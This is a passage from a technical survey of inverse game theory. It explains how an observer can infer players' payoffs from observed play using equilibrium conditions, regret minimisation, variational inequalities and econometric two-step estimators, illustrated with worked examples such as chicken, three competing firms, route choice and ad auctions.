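- A utilitarian Nash equilibrium has the highest total payoff of all Nash equilibria.
- An adversarial equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player would be worse off if the other deviated.
- A coordination equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every player gets the highest payoff the game offers them.

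Applied to chicken, the five concepts give very different predictions:

| Concept | Play in chicken | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian cooperative strategy | Both give way | 12 |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | Both give way half the time; each driver dares alone a quarter of the time | 10.5 |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | Each gives way two thirds of the time, independently | 9.33 |
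| Adversarial equilibrium | None exists | |
| Coordination equilibrium | None exists | |

For the cooperative, adversarial and coordination concepts, the conditions are linear in the rewards, so the observer can find the MAP estimate with a quadratic programme as before. With $B_a$ for the averaging matrix when the players always choose joint action $a$, the cooperative condition is

$$(B_\pi-B_a)\,D_\pi(r_1+r_2)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every joint action } a.$$

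When the players cooperate, the conditions on their rewards involve only the sum of the two. Observed play therefore gives information only about that sum, and how the estimate divides it between the players depends entirely on the prior. The adversarial conditions reduce to the minimax conditions when the rewards add to zero, so the adversarial version includes the zero-sum method as a special case.

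The two remaining concepts are more awkward, because whether an equilibrium has the highest total depends on equilibria that the observer never sees. Lin, Adams and Beling require the observed play to be an equilibrium and then choose the rewards with a linear programme. It maximises

$$\sum_s\Big(V^{\pi}(s)-\lambda\big(y(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\big)\Big)$$

minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the players' total value, $y(s)$ is the highest total they could reach by cooperating for one step and then returning to the observed policies, and $\lambda$ is now a weight that the observer sets. The programme thus looks for rewards under which the players lose little by not cooperating. This is a preference among rewards and does not guarantee that the observed equilibrium is the best one. It also counts against games like chicken, where the drivers earn 9.33 in total and could have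 had 12.

Lin, Adams and Beling tested four of the concepts on two small grid games. Two players walk to their goals and receive 1 on arrival, with later arrivals worth less. If they step onto the same square, they usually bounce back. The players have separate goals in the first game and share one in the second, where two barriers block a player's way half the time. In the coordination version of both games, players are rewarded only if they arrive together. The table shows the error in the recovered rewards after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the error for the first game, then the second.

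| Concept the players followed | Method built for that concept | Single-player method | Reddy and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015, 0.0002 | 0.061, 0.060 | 0.104, 0.106 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026, 0.026 | 0.409, 0.319 | 0.085, 0.083 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 0.0013, 0.0000 | 0.287, 0.311 | 0.089, 0.083 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0, 0 | 0.271, 0.283 | 0.104, 0.103 |

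Errors of zero are surprising because many different rewards can explain the same play. Lin, Adams and Beling point out that the policies were exact equilibria of the assumed type, that the priors and penalties contained strong information about the games, and that tuning the penalties helped. Someone observing real players wouldn't know the true rewards, so they couldn't check the tuning against them. Rescaling also hides any error in the size of the rewards.

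The method is less accurate when part of the policy is missing. When Lin, Adams and Beling replaced the players' choices with random ones in one of the first grid game's 72 states, the error for the Nash version rose from 0 to 0.052. When they did this in ten states, the error was 0.116, higher than the error of Reddy and colleagues' method with complete policies.

One experiment applied the adversarial equilibrium method to football without assuming that the game was zero-sum. With the strong covariance and the medium prior mean, between the weak and strong ones, a player using the recovered rewards won 24.9% of rounds and lost 24.9% against a player who knew the true rewards. With the weak mean, the player won 20.4% and lost 25.5%. Dropping the zero-sum assumption therefore did little harm as long as the prior was informative.

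### Knowing the concept in advance

Lin, Adams and Beling acknowledge that the observer has to know the solution concept beforehand, because the players' actions do not reveal it. Two drivers who always give way may be cooperating in a game of chicken, or they may be selfish players in a game where neither gains by driving straight on. If they are in fact playing chicken, an observer who assumes they are selfish will rule out the true payoffs, even though those payoffs fit the drivers' behavior perfectly under cooperation. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if a stranger replaced one of the drivers.

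Naming a solution concept also does not always determine which play to expect. Under each concept in Lin, Adams and Beling, only the payoff is unique, though they treat the play as unique whenever it exists. In an example from Bajari and colleagues, two players each get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Matching on the first action and matching on the second each qualify as a cooperative strategy, a coordination equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The likelihood cannot be 1 for both, so the observer still needs a rule for choosing between them.

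The experiments tested each solution concept's method only on play that satisfied that concept, so they do not measure the harm from assuming the wrong one. Reddy and colleagues' method, which assumes Nash equilibrium, was also tested on other kinds of play, but it provides little evidence about this harm because it did no better on Nash play than on the others.

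## Fitting rewards through the players' possible gains from deviating

Computing an equilibrium is difficult, but an observer with a record of play can test a candidate reward without doing so. The observer only needs to check whether any player could have earned more under that reward, given what the others did. This requires computing one best response per player, and each of these is a single-player problem. If no player could have gained, the play is an equilibrium under the candidate. Otherwise, the players' regrets, the amounts they could have gained, measure how badly the candidate fits.

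Suppose three firms sell the same product at a price of 10 minus their total output. They all have the same unit cost $c$, which the observer doesn't know. Firm $i$ produces $q_i$ and earns

$$q_i\,(10-q_1-q_2-q_3-c).$$

If the other two firms produce $Q_{-i}$ in total, the firm's best response is to produce $(10-c-Q_{-i})/2$. Switching from its actual output to this one would raise its profit by the square of the difference between them.

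When each firm produces 2, the best response is $3-c/2$. This equals 2 only if $c=2$, so the observer infers a cost of 2. Now suppose the outputs are 2, 2 and 2.6. The first two firms' choices are optimal only if $c=1.4$ and the third firm's only if $c=0.8$, so no cost makes this play an equilibrium. The observer can still look for the cost that minimises the total gain,

$$2\left(\frac{1.4-c}{2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0.8-c}{2}\right)^2.$$

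The minimum is at $c=1.2$, where the three firms together could gain only 0.06. At $c=2$ they could gain 0.54.

If the true cost is 2 and the third firm produced too much by mistake, the estimate is wrong by 0.8. But one round is very little evidence. Over many rounds, the estimate is 10 minus four thirds of the average total output, so the firms' errors cancel out if they average zero.

### Explaining an equilibrium is easier than computing one

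With many players, the payoff tables are so large that even writing down the inequalities can be impractical. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) studies games with a more compact description, in which a player's payoff is the sum of a few unknown values. In a congestion game, for example, a driver's total delay is the sum of the delays on the roads they use, and each road's delay depends only on how many drivers use it. With ten drivers, each road has ten unknown values. In a graphical game, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of a few neighbours. If everyone has three actions, a player with two neighbours has 27 unknown payoffs, however many other players there are.

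Let $v_i(o)$ be the value to player $i$ of an outcome $o$, such as sharing a certain road with two others. In a Nash equilibrium, every action $a$ that the player uses must satisfy

$$\sum_o v_i(o)\,\big(P(o\mid a)-P(o\mid a')\big)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every alternative } a',$$

where $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability of the outcome when player $i$ chooses $a$ and the others follow their observed strategies. The observer can often compute these probabilities without listing every joint action. To find out how likely it is that two other drivers use a road, for instance, one can go through the drivers one at a time and update the probability of each possible count. Correlated equilibria work the same way if the observer can describe them as a mixture of a manageable number of independent strategies.

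The result is a linear programme whose size grows only polynomially with the number of players and actions. Explaining a Nash equilibrium is therefore easy in these games, although computing one is PPAD-complete even with two players. The programme can also combine several games between the same players, such as choosing routes on days when different roads are closed.

The observer has to know the game's structure, though. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that inferring the values is NP-hard if the observer must also work out who affects whom, so a polynomial-time method is unlikely to exist. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause can be satisfied in three ways. Each clause becomes a game, and each variable becomes a player with two actions, "true" and "false". One of three players in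 each game is linked to a dummy player, but the observer doesn't know which one. A linked player must prefer the action they took, so the observer must choose a link for every game without implying that the same player prefers "true" in one game and "false" in another. This amounts to satisfying all the clauses. With three candidates in each of 20 games, there are about 3.5 billion possible combinations.

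To exclude the all-zero reward, Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each player's values to add to one. They note that this is not enough in graphical games, where giving every outcome the same value satisfies the constraint and explains any play. They suggest choosing the non-negative values with the highest entropy instead. But equal values have the highest entropy, so maximizing entropy would select the solution it is meant to avoid.

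### Predictions with no more regret than the observed play

Waugh and colleagues use regret to predict play without first deciding on a payoff function. They assume that each player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, with the same unknown weights $w$ for everyone. In their main example, seven drivers choose routes home, and the features are travel time, distance, fuel and time spent stationary.

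A deviation $f$ is a rule such as "take the tunnel whenever the mediator recommends the bridge". Let $r_f(\sigma)$ be the average change in the deviating player's features when everyone else follows the joint distribution $\sigma$. The player's average gain is then $r_f(\sigma)\cdot w$. Since the observer doesn't know $w$, Waugh and colleagues require the predicted play $\hat\sigma$ to have no more regret than the observed play $\tilde\sigma$ under any weights at all:

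$$\max_f\, r_f(\hat\sigma)\cdot w\ \le\ \max_f\, r_f(\tilde\sigma)\cdot w\quad\text{for every } w.$$

This is an infinite list of conditions, but they prove that it is equivalent to a finite one. Each vector for the predicted play must be a weighted average of the vectors for the observed play:

$$r_f(\hat\sigma)=\sum_g \eta_{f,g}\,r_g(\tilde\sigma),\qquad \eta_{f,g}\ge0,\quad \sum_g\eta_{f,g}=1.$$

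If this holds, no $w$ can make the predicted regret exceed the largest observed one, because an average never exceeds the largest value being averaged. If it fails, some $w$ gives the predicted vector a higher regret than every observed one. The conditions are linear in $\hat\sigma$ and $\eta$. Waugh and colleagues call the distributions that satisfy them inverse correlated equilibria.

The conditions cover the true weights, so if no deviation would have gained the observed players more than $\varepsilon$, none would gain them more than $\varepsilon$ under the predicted play either. An observer who knows something about the weights, for example that nobody likes delays, can relax the conditions to cover only plausible weights.

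Many distributions usually satisfy the conditions, including the observed play itself. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which has the form

$$\hat\sigma(a)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\sum_f r_f(a)\cdot\lambda_f\Big).$$

Here $r_f(a)$ is the change in features when the joint action is $a$, and the optimisation finds a weight vector $\lambda_f$ for each deviation $f$. Joint actions that leave players with large regrets are therefore improbable. Averaging the vectors $\lambda_f$ gives an estimate of the payoff weights, but the guarantee applies to the predicted play, not to this estimate.

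Estimating a whole correlated equilibrium takes a lot of data, but this method needs only the average changes in the features. With $F$ deviations and $K$ features, the observer needs about

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2FK}{\delta}$$

rounds to estimate the regrets to within $\varepsilon$, on a scale set by the largest possible change in a feature and the total size of the weights. If the seven drivers have four routes each, there are 84 ways to switch from one route to another. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 1,900 rounds. With ten drivers it gives about 1,970, although the number of joint actions rises from 16,384 to over a million. The computation doesn't scale as well, because the algorithm has to sum over all joint actions unless the game has a compact structure.

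In the simulated routing game, the method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting how often each joint action occurred became more accurate than the method only after about 10,000 observations. Waugh and colleagues then changed the game and predicted the drivers' new behaviour from the old observations. The table gives the prediction error (log loss), which would be about 2.7 for the true distribution and about 6.8 for a uniform guess.

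| Change to the game | Waugh and colleagues | Logistic regression on the same features |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 3.09 | 4.18 |
| Eighth driver | 3.48 | 4.06 |
| Fuel matters more to drivers | 3.14 | 3.50 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 2.97 | 3.35 |

The drivers followed the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, but the method assumes that they care only about regret. The method could therefore never match their behaviour exactly, though it still predicted well.

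Waugh and colleagues also tested the method on people. In a laboratory game, four students decided in each round whether to enter a market that became less profitable with every entrant. With only the expected payoffs as input, the regret method predicted the students' choices better than logistic regression at every sample size. With the history of play added, logistic regression was better with little data and the regret method was better with more. Past choices and rewards apparently captured much of the strategic behaviour by themselves.

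The other test used tax records to predict when six hotel chains would open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties. Compared with a model that used only the frequency of each outcome, the regret method reduced the prediction error by 6.3%, a single-player method by 4.3% and logistic regression by 2.6%. All three were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act in a given quarter. The regret method was better at predicting which chain would act, where competition should matter. But the gain is small, and the model treated all six chains as identical apart from the number of hotels they owned.

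### Inverse variational inequalities

Firms choose prices and quantities from a continuous range, so there is no finite list of deviations to check. Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization*, use marginal payoffs instead, meaning the rate at which a player's payoff changes with their own action. Let $x$ hold all the players' actions and let $F(x)$ hold their marginal payoffs with the signs reversed. If each payoff is concave in the player's own action, $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

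$$F(x^*)^{\top}(x-x^*)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every feasible } x.$$

This is a variational inequality. It means that no player can gain by moving a little in any permitted direction. In the inverse problem, the observer knows the actions $\hat x$ and looks for payoffs that make the inequality as nearly true as possible. The error for one observation is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which

$$F(\hat x)^{\top}(x-\hat x)\ \ge\ -\varepsilon\quad\text{for every feasible } x.$$

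Bertsimas and colleagues use duality to replace this infinite family of inequalities with a few inequalities and some extra variables. The observed actions are fixed numbers in these inequalities, so the problem is convex whenever the payoffs are linear in the unknown parameters, even if they depend on the actions in complicated ways. For two firms that compete on price, linear demand gives a linear programme. A logit model of demand, which is not linear in its parameters, gives a non-convex problem that may have several local solutions.

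The method doesn't require the game to have only one equilibrium, because it tests only the observed one. It also works when limits on the players' choices are binding. If each of the three firms had a capacity of 2, outputs of 2, 2 and 2 would be an equilibrium for any cost up to 2, since firms with lower costs would like to produce more but can't. A method that sets marginal profits to zero would wrongly estimate the cost as exactly 2. Price caps in regulated markets cause the same problem.

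Bertsimas and colleagues aim to predict behaviour and do not claim to recover the true payoffs. They prove that, under mild conditions, a model that fits the existing data well will also fit new data from the same source well. They also offer a version that makes no assumption about the form of the payoffs and chooses the smoothest function that roughly fits the observations.

However, the error measure treats each player's marginal payoff as constant all the way to the end of the player's range. With the outputs 2, 2 and 2.6 again, any cost between 0.8 and 1.4 gives the first two firms a positive marginal profit and the third a negative one. The measure therefore compares the actual outputs with a plan in which the first two firms produce at full capacity and the third produces nothing. The best-fitting cost is 1.4 if each firm's capacity is 5, and 0.8 if it is 3. Capacity shouldn't matter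 here, because all the best responses are well below it. The estimate based on actual gains is 1.2 in both cases.

### The centre of the feasible set

When many parameter vectors fit the data perfectly, the observer still has to choose among them. If the payoffs are linear in the parameters, multiplying a vector that fits by a positive number gives another that fits, so these vectors form a cone. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) chooses the cone's incenter, which is the direction farthest in angle from the boundary. With two parameters, for example, the data might restrict the direction to between 10 and 70 degrees. The incenter is then at 40 degrees and can be wrong by at most 30, whereas an arbitrary choice from that range could be wrong by 60.

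The incenter also tolerates changes in the data best, because each observation determines part of the boundary. But its definition requires the cone to have some width. A firm that produces more than zero and less than its capacity gives an equation instead of an inequality, which makes the cone flat. Mistakes by the players can leave no feasible parameters. Cui and colleagues therefore also define a loss that penalises parameters under which a deviation would be profitable, or would reduce the player's reward too little for its size. An algorithm can minimise this loss even when no parameters fit perfectly.

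They tested their methods on simulated competition between three firms, with 500 observations in each of 50 games. The average error in the normalised parameter vectors was 0.56 for their best version and 1.09 for the best alternative. The average error in the predicted equilibrium was 1.25, compared with 3.20. Their best version used extra information about the shape of the payoffs, but a version without it also beat all the alternatives. If the normalised vectors have length 1, an error of 0.56 corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees, so the recovered parameters were still far from the true ones.

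In a third test, on a road network with 76 links, Cui and colleagues compared their method only with a random guess. They excluded the method of Bertsimas and colleagues, saying it would need infinitely many constraints. That reason is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which uses duality to avoid this problem and applies the method to road traffic.

### The suboptimality loss

Feik and colleagues return to the players' actual gains. With payoffs $\theta^{\top}\varphi_i(x)$, where $\varphi_i$ lists known features and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights, their suboptimality loss for an observation $\hat x$ is

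$$\ell_{\mathrm{sub}}(\theta)=\sum_i\max_{x_i}\ \theta^{\top}\big(\varphi_i(x_i,\hat x_{-i})-\varphi_i(\hat x)\big).$$

The loss is the sum of the players' regrets, averaged over all observations if there are several. The gain from any fixed deviation is linear in $\theta$. Each player's regret is the maximum of these gains, so it is convex in $\theta$, and so is the sum of the regrets. Every local minimum of the loss is therefore a global minimum.

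To minimise it, Feik and colleagues use mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that can keep the weights non-negative and adding to one. Each step has three parts:

1. For every observation and player, compute the best response to the others' recorded actions under the current weights.
2. Average the differences between the features of these best responses and those of the recorded actions.
3. Adjust the weights to make the best responses less attractive.

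In the three-firm example, suppose the current guess for the cost is 2 and the outputs are 2, 2 and 2.6. The best responses are 1.7, 1.7 and 2, so the firms produced 1.2 more in total than their best responses. The algorithm therefore lowers the guess. At a cost of 1.2, the best responses are 2.1, 2.1 and 2.4. The differences between the outputs and the best responses now add to zero, so the algorithm stops.

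The gradient treats the best responses as fixed, although they change with the weights. This causes no error, because a small change in an optimal action has no first-order effect on its payoff. The other players' actions come from the record and don't depend on the candidate reward, unlike in the nested loop, where holding equilibrium policies fixed could push the reward in the wrong direction.

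Goktas and colleagues also look for parameters that minimise regret. They treat the search as a min-max problem, minimising over payoff parameters while maximising over deviations. Their algorithms run in polynomial time given access to suitable gradients, and one version works with sampled behaviour.

Feik and colleagues compared the suboptimality loss with the variational-inequality loss of Bertsimas and colleagues in a simulation with 20 firms and 7 markets. Each firm could sell in only some of the markets and chose how much to supply to each. Demand varied with an observable signal. In each of 50 randomly generated games, the researchers fitted both methods to 20 equilibria with random errors added to the quantities, then used them to predict the equilibria for 50 new signals. With 20 firms and 20 observed equilibria, each step of the algorithm required computing 400 best responses and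 no equilibria.

With almost no noise, both methods predicted nearly perfectly. Once the noise reached about 5% of the size of the quantities, the older method's prediction error rose sharply, while the new method's error grew slowly. At high noise levels, more data made the older method worse. Feik and colleagues explain that the older method can reconcile contradictory observations by choosing payoffs whose marginal values hardly respond to the players' actions. Such payoffs make the measured errors small but provide little information about where the equilibrium is. The new loss keeps this information because best responses depend on how payoffs curve away from the observed actions.

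The advantage disappears in games like the running example, where the two losses are identical. The noise in the simulation also represented measurement error and did not depend on the payoffs, whereas real players' mistakes often do.

### From small gains to accurate predictions

A small possible gain doesn't always mean that the observed play is close to the predicted equilibrium. Feik and colleagues relate the two by proving that

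$$\Big(\mu-\frac L2\Big)\,\ell_{\mathrm{pred}}\ \le\ \ell_{\mathrm{sub}}\ \le\ \ell_{\mathrm{VI}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{pred}}$ is the squared distance from the observed play to the nearest equilibrium, and $\ell_{\mathrm{VI}}$ is the variational-inequality loss. The constant $L$ limits how quickly a player's marginal payoff changes with their own action, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the players' incentives together push them back towards equilibrium. If $\mu > L/2$, reducing the players' total gain from deviating to zero also reduces the prediction error $\ell_{\mathrm{pred}}$ to zero.

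In the three-firm example, $\mu=1$ and $L=2$, so the left-hand side is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. A direct calculation shows that the total gain is never less than a quarter of the squared distance. At the estimated cost of 1.2, the equilibrium output is 2.2 per firm. The squared distance from the observed outputs is 0.24 and the total gain is 0.06, exactly a quarter. The theorem can therefore give no guarantee even for games in which the method works well. In the 20-firm simulation, production costs rose faster as output increased, which makes a sharper version of the bound informative.

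If a game has several equilibria, even a perfect fit may not be enough to predict play. Suppose an observer of chicken sees the row driver dare and the column driver swerve. Under the true payoffs, neither driver could gain by deviating, so the loss is zero. But a solver that uses these payoffs to predict the next encounter may return the equilibrium in which only the column driver dares. Prediction therefore requires a rule for selecting among equilibria, even though fitting the payoffs does not.

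The observer must still fix the scale of the payoffs by convention, and requiring non-negative weights that add to one doesn't always work. In the three-firm example, the price formula sets the scale. But if the observer had to estimate the whole profit function $q_i(a-bQ-c)$, where $Q$ is total output, the weights $a=c=\tfrac12$ and $b=0$ would meet this requirement and make profits zero at every output. The observer would have to fix a parameter that affects incentives, for example by setting $b=1$.

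Finally, convexity depends on the payoffs being linear in the unknown parameters. One can still compute gains for a more flexible model, such as a neural network, but the search may then stop at a poor local solution. The observer's choice of features therefore matters, because a motive the features omit will look like a mistake or distort the other weights.

### Players who are still learning

So far, the observer has treated the gains as departures from a stable equilibrium. Players who are still learning may not have reached one. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, study advertisers who bid repeatedly for places next to search results. Rivals come and go and the platform keeps changing, so advertisers are unlikely to have correct beliefs about one another. Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that each advertiser did nearly as well over the whole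 period as they would have done with the best constant bid:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(U_i(b',b_{-i}^t;v_i)-U_i(b^t;v_i)\Big)\ \le\ \varepsilon_i\quad\text{for every constant bid } b'.$$

Here $b^t$ is the list of bids in auction $t$, $U_i$ is advertiser $i$'s payoff and $v_i$ is the value of a click to them. Many learning algorithms satisfy this condition with an $\varepsilon_i$ that shrinks over time, and the observer doesn't need to know which algorithm an advertiser uses. If no one's bids change, the condition with $\varepsilon_i=0$ is the usual condition for a Nash equilibrium.

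Since the observer knows neither the value nor the regret, Nekipelov and colleagues look for all pairs $(v_i,\varepsilon_i)$ that fit the record, which they call the rationalizable set. An advertiser's payoff is the value of the clicks minus their cost. If a constant bid $b'$ would have changed the average number of clicks by $\Delta x(b')$ and the average cost by $\Delta p(b')$, the condition becomes

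$$v_i\,\Delta x(b')-\Delta p(b')\ \le\ \varepsilon_i.$$

Each alternative bid thus gives one linear inequality in two unknowns, so the set is convex and easy to compute.

For example, suppose an advertiser's changing bids brought 100 clicks a day for \$100. A low constant bid would have brought 70 clicks for \$40, and a high one 120 clicks for \$130. If each click is worth $v$ dollars to the advertiser, its daily regret is at least $60-30v$ from the low bid and at least $20v-30$ from the high one. At every value of $v$, at least one of these is positive, so an observer who assumed equilibrium would find no value that explains the bids. The lowest possible regret is \$6 a day, at a value of \$1.80 per click. If the observer allows a regret of \$10 a day, the value can be anywhere from about \$1.67 to \$2.

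*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) takes the pair with the lowest regret as an estimate. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) computes such an estimate by trying 60 possible values for each bidder and comparing the actual bids with 60 constant ones. But the pair with the lowest regret may not be the true one, because a bidder who is still experimenting can have much higher regret. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) suggests that the shape of the whole set may also help identify the learning algorithm.

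The weaker assumption requires little extra data. When clicks and costs vary reasonably smoothly with the bid, the error in the estimated set after $N$ auctions is of order $(\log N/N)^{1/3}$. An earlier method that assumed a static Nash equilibrium had an error of order $N^{-1/3}$. For a million auctions, the two rates differ by a factor of about 2.4.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to auction data from Microsoft. They estimate that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% less than a click is worth to them. In each advertiser's account, some listings had almost no regret, as they would in equilibrium. Most had clearly positive regret, which suggests the advertiser was still learning how to bid on them. Among these, listings with higher regret relative to their value tended to have bids further below that value, though the relationship was weak. The true values are unknown, so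 these findings depend on the assumption that advertisers had low regret.

The calculation also holds rivals' bids fixed. If an advertiser had bid more from the start, rivals might have raised their bids too, and the advertiser would then have gained less than the formula implies. An advertiser who kept bids low to avoid this would appear to have regret, or to value clicks less than they do.

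## Splitting the game into one learning problem per player

To compute an advertiser's regret, Nekipelov and colleagues needed only the rivals' recorded bids. In a game with many states, a deviation can lead to situations where the record does not show what the others would do next, so the observer needs a model of their behaviour. The observer usually estimates the other players' policies from the record and holds them fixed, as if they were part of the environment, then solves an ordinary single-player inverse problem for each player.

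If $\hat\pi_{-i}$ stands for the others' estimated policies, player $i$ faces a Markov decision process with

$$\hat P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\hat\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}),\qquad \hat r_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\hat\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

### When holding the others fixed is valid

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so it is optimal in this decision process. The observer can therefore test a candidate reward without solving the game or choosing among its equilibria, as is also true of the regret methods.

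This argument fails if the record mixes several equilibria. Suppose many pairs of drivers play chicken with the payoffs used earlier. In half the pairs only the first driver ever dares, and in the other half only the second does. An observer who pools the pairs would conclude that each driver faces an opponent who dares half the time. Against such an opponent, daring yields 3.5 on average and giving way yields 4, so nobody should dare. To explain why drivers dare half the time, the observer would have to raise the payoff from daring alone from 7 to 8.

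An observer can hold the opponent fixed and still let the reward depend on the opponent's actions. The single-player account of the running example failed because it kept only the average $\hat r_i$. The observer can instead write $r_i$ as a function of everyone's actions with a few unknown parameters, and average over the opponents' actions only to compute the reward the player expected. The log-odds equations for quantal response equilibrium are an example of this approach.

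The main cost comes from errors in the estimated policies. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the damage for $N$ players whose rewards are at most $r_{\max}$. If no estimated policy differs from the true one by more than $c$ in any state, the errors can shift the total reward that a learned policy earns, relative to the original player's, by at most

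$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}\,N\,c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound is 4 for two players, an error of 1%, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1. In comparison, the most any policy can earn in total is 10. The bound also depends on the worst error in any state, including states the players hardly ever visit.

### The economists' two-step estimators

Economists developed this approach to study firms that open shops, close them or invest over many years. They start from a result for a single decision-maker. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, show that an observer can often calculate the value of future choices from the probabilities of those choices, without repeatedly solving the decision problem. The random part of the model is a shock to the value of each action, which the decision-maker sees and the observer doesn't. If the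 shocks follow the extreme value distribution, the values $v$ of two actions satisfy

$$v(a',s)-v(a,s)=\log\Pr(a'\mid s)-\log\Pr(a\mid s).$$

For example, if a manager replaces machines of a certain age 20% of the time, keeping such a machine must be worth 1.39 more than replacing it, in units set by the size of the shocks.

Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, extend the idea to firms that compete in many local markets. Each firm knows its own shock but only the distribution of its rivals' shocks. The estimator has three steps:

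1. Estimate the probability $P$ of each firm's actions in each state, for example from their frequencies.
2. Calculate what each firm can expect from each action today if everyone, including the firm itself, follows $P$ from then on.
3. Convert these values into choice probabilities $\Psi_i(a_i\mid s;P,\theta)$ and find the profit parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded actions most probable.

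In step 2, the value of each state solves a system of linear equations,

$$V_i=(I-\gamma F_P)^{-1}\sum_{a_i}P_i(a_i)\circ\big(\hat r_i(a_i)+e_i(a_i)\big),$$

where $F_P$ holds the transition probabilities under $P$, $e_i(a_i)$ is the average shock when the firm chooses $a_i$, and $\circ$ multiplies state by state. Step 3 maximises

$$Q(\theta,P)=\frac1M\sum_{m,t,i}\log\Psi_i(a_{imt}\mid s_{mt};P,\theta)$$

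over $M$ markets. Aguirregabiria and Mira call this a pseudo-likelihood because $\Psi$ gives the firms' responses to $P$, which need not be an equilibrium for the candidate $\theta$. The expensive matrix inverse depends only on $P$, so the observer computes it once instead of once per candidate. If profits are linear in $\theta$ and the shocks are normal, step 3 is a standard probit regression.

Many decisions, such as how much to invest, are not choices from a short list. Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007), in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, cover these too. They assume that a firm with a more favourable shock invests more, so a firm whose investment is at the 90th percentile for its state must have had a shock at the 90th percentile. This gives the firm's policy as a function of its shock. The observer then simulates many possible futures, some under the estimated policies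 $\hat\pi$ and some in which one firm switches to an alternative policy $\pi_i'$. The estimate of $\theta$ minimises the average of

$$\Big(\min\big\{V_i(s;\hat\pi_i,\hat\pi_{-i};\theta)-V_i(s;\pi_i',\hat\pi_{-i};\theta),\ 0\big\}\Big)^2$$

over a selection of firms, states and alternatives. A parameter vector scores badly if a firm could have gained by switching, as in the regret methods of the previous section. But here the observer checks a sample of deviations instead of computing best responses. If profits are linear in $\theta$, the value of each policy is a fixed vector times $\theta$, so one round of simulation serves every candidate. When the data do not determine $\theta$, a version of the method returns the set of parameters that fit.

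The observer must also decide how to handle states that never occur in the record. Bajari, Benkard and Levin suggest either extrapolating the policies from observed states or leaving out the equilibrium conditions for the unobserved ones. Extrapolation can get rivals' responses in those states wrong, while omission leaves fewer conditions to restrict the parameters.

### Small-sample bias and repeated updating

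Noisy estimates of the rivals' behaviour make the final estimates noisy and also bias the estimated effect of competition towards zero. Suppose a firm's log-odds of opening a shop fall by 2 when its rival's probability of opening rises from 0 to 1. There are many states, and the rival opens with probability 30% in half of them and 70% in the rest. An observer who sees each state twice will estimate the rival's probability as 0, ½ or 1. The true probabilities have a variance of 0.04 across states, and sampling error adds 0.105. In a linear approximation, the estimated effect is multiplied by $0.04/0.145$, which shrinks it from 2 to about 0.55. With 50 observations per state, it would be about 1.8.

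Aguirregabiria and Mira find even stronger bias in simulations. Five firms decide each year whether to operate in a market that can be any of five sizes. A state consists of the market's size and which firms were open the year before, so there are $2^5\times5=160$ states. Each simulated data set has 400 markets, or 2.5 observations per state on average, so most of the recorded frequencies are 0 or 1. The table shows estimates averaged over 1,000 data sets for three parameter values, each from a different experiment.

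| Source of the firms' choice probabilities | Effect of rivals (true value 1) | Effect of rivals (true value 2) | Entry cost (true value 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 1.01 | 2.01 | 4.05 |
| Recorded frequencies | 0.10 | 0.03 | 2.75 |
| Logit regression for each firm | 0.92 | 2.07 | 4.05 |
| Repeated updating | 1.05 | 1.79 | 4.04 |

The effect of competition almost disappears when it is estimated from recorded frequencies. The spread of the estimates doesn't reveal this error. When the true effect was 2, the estimates from frequencies were consistently wrong, yet their standard deviation was only 0.31, compared with 0.67 for repeated updating.

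Repeated updating adds a fourth step to the estimator. The observer replaces $P$ with the choice probabilities $\Psi(\hat\theta,P)$ the model just predicted and returns to step 2. When this process converges, the probabilities are best responses to themselves, so they form an equilibrium under the estimated parameters. The observer finds this equilibrium without solving a game for each candidate $\theta$.

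In the running example, the updating corrects wrong starting values. Suppose the players follow a quantal response equilibrium with a rationality parameter of 1, and the observer knows the payoffs except for their scale, whose true value is 1. In a long record of play, the row player uses the first action 48.9% of the time and the column player 39.1%, but the observer starts with 50% and 40% for $P$. The successive estimates of the scale are 0.89, 0.89, 0.99 and 1.00. Substituting the frequencies into the equilibrium equations without re-estimating the scale would move them away from the equilibrium, as it did earlier.

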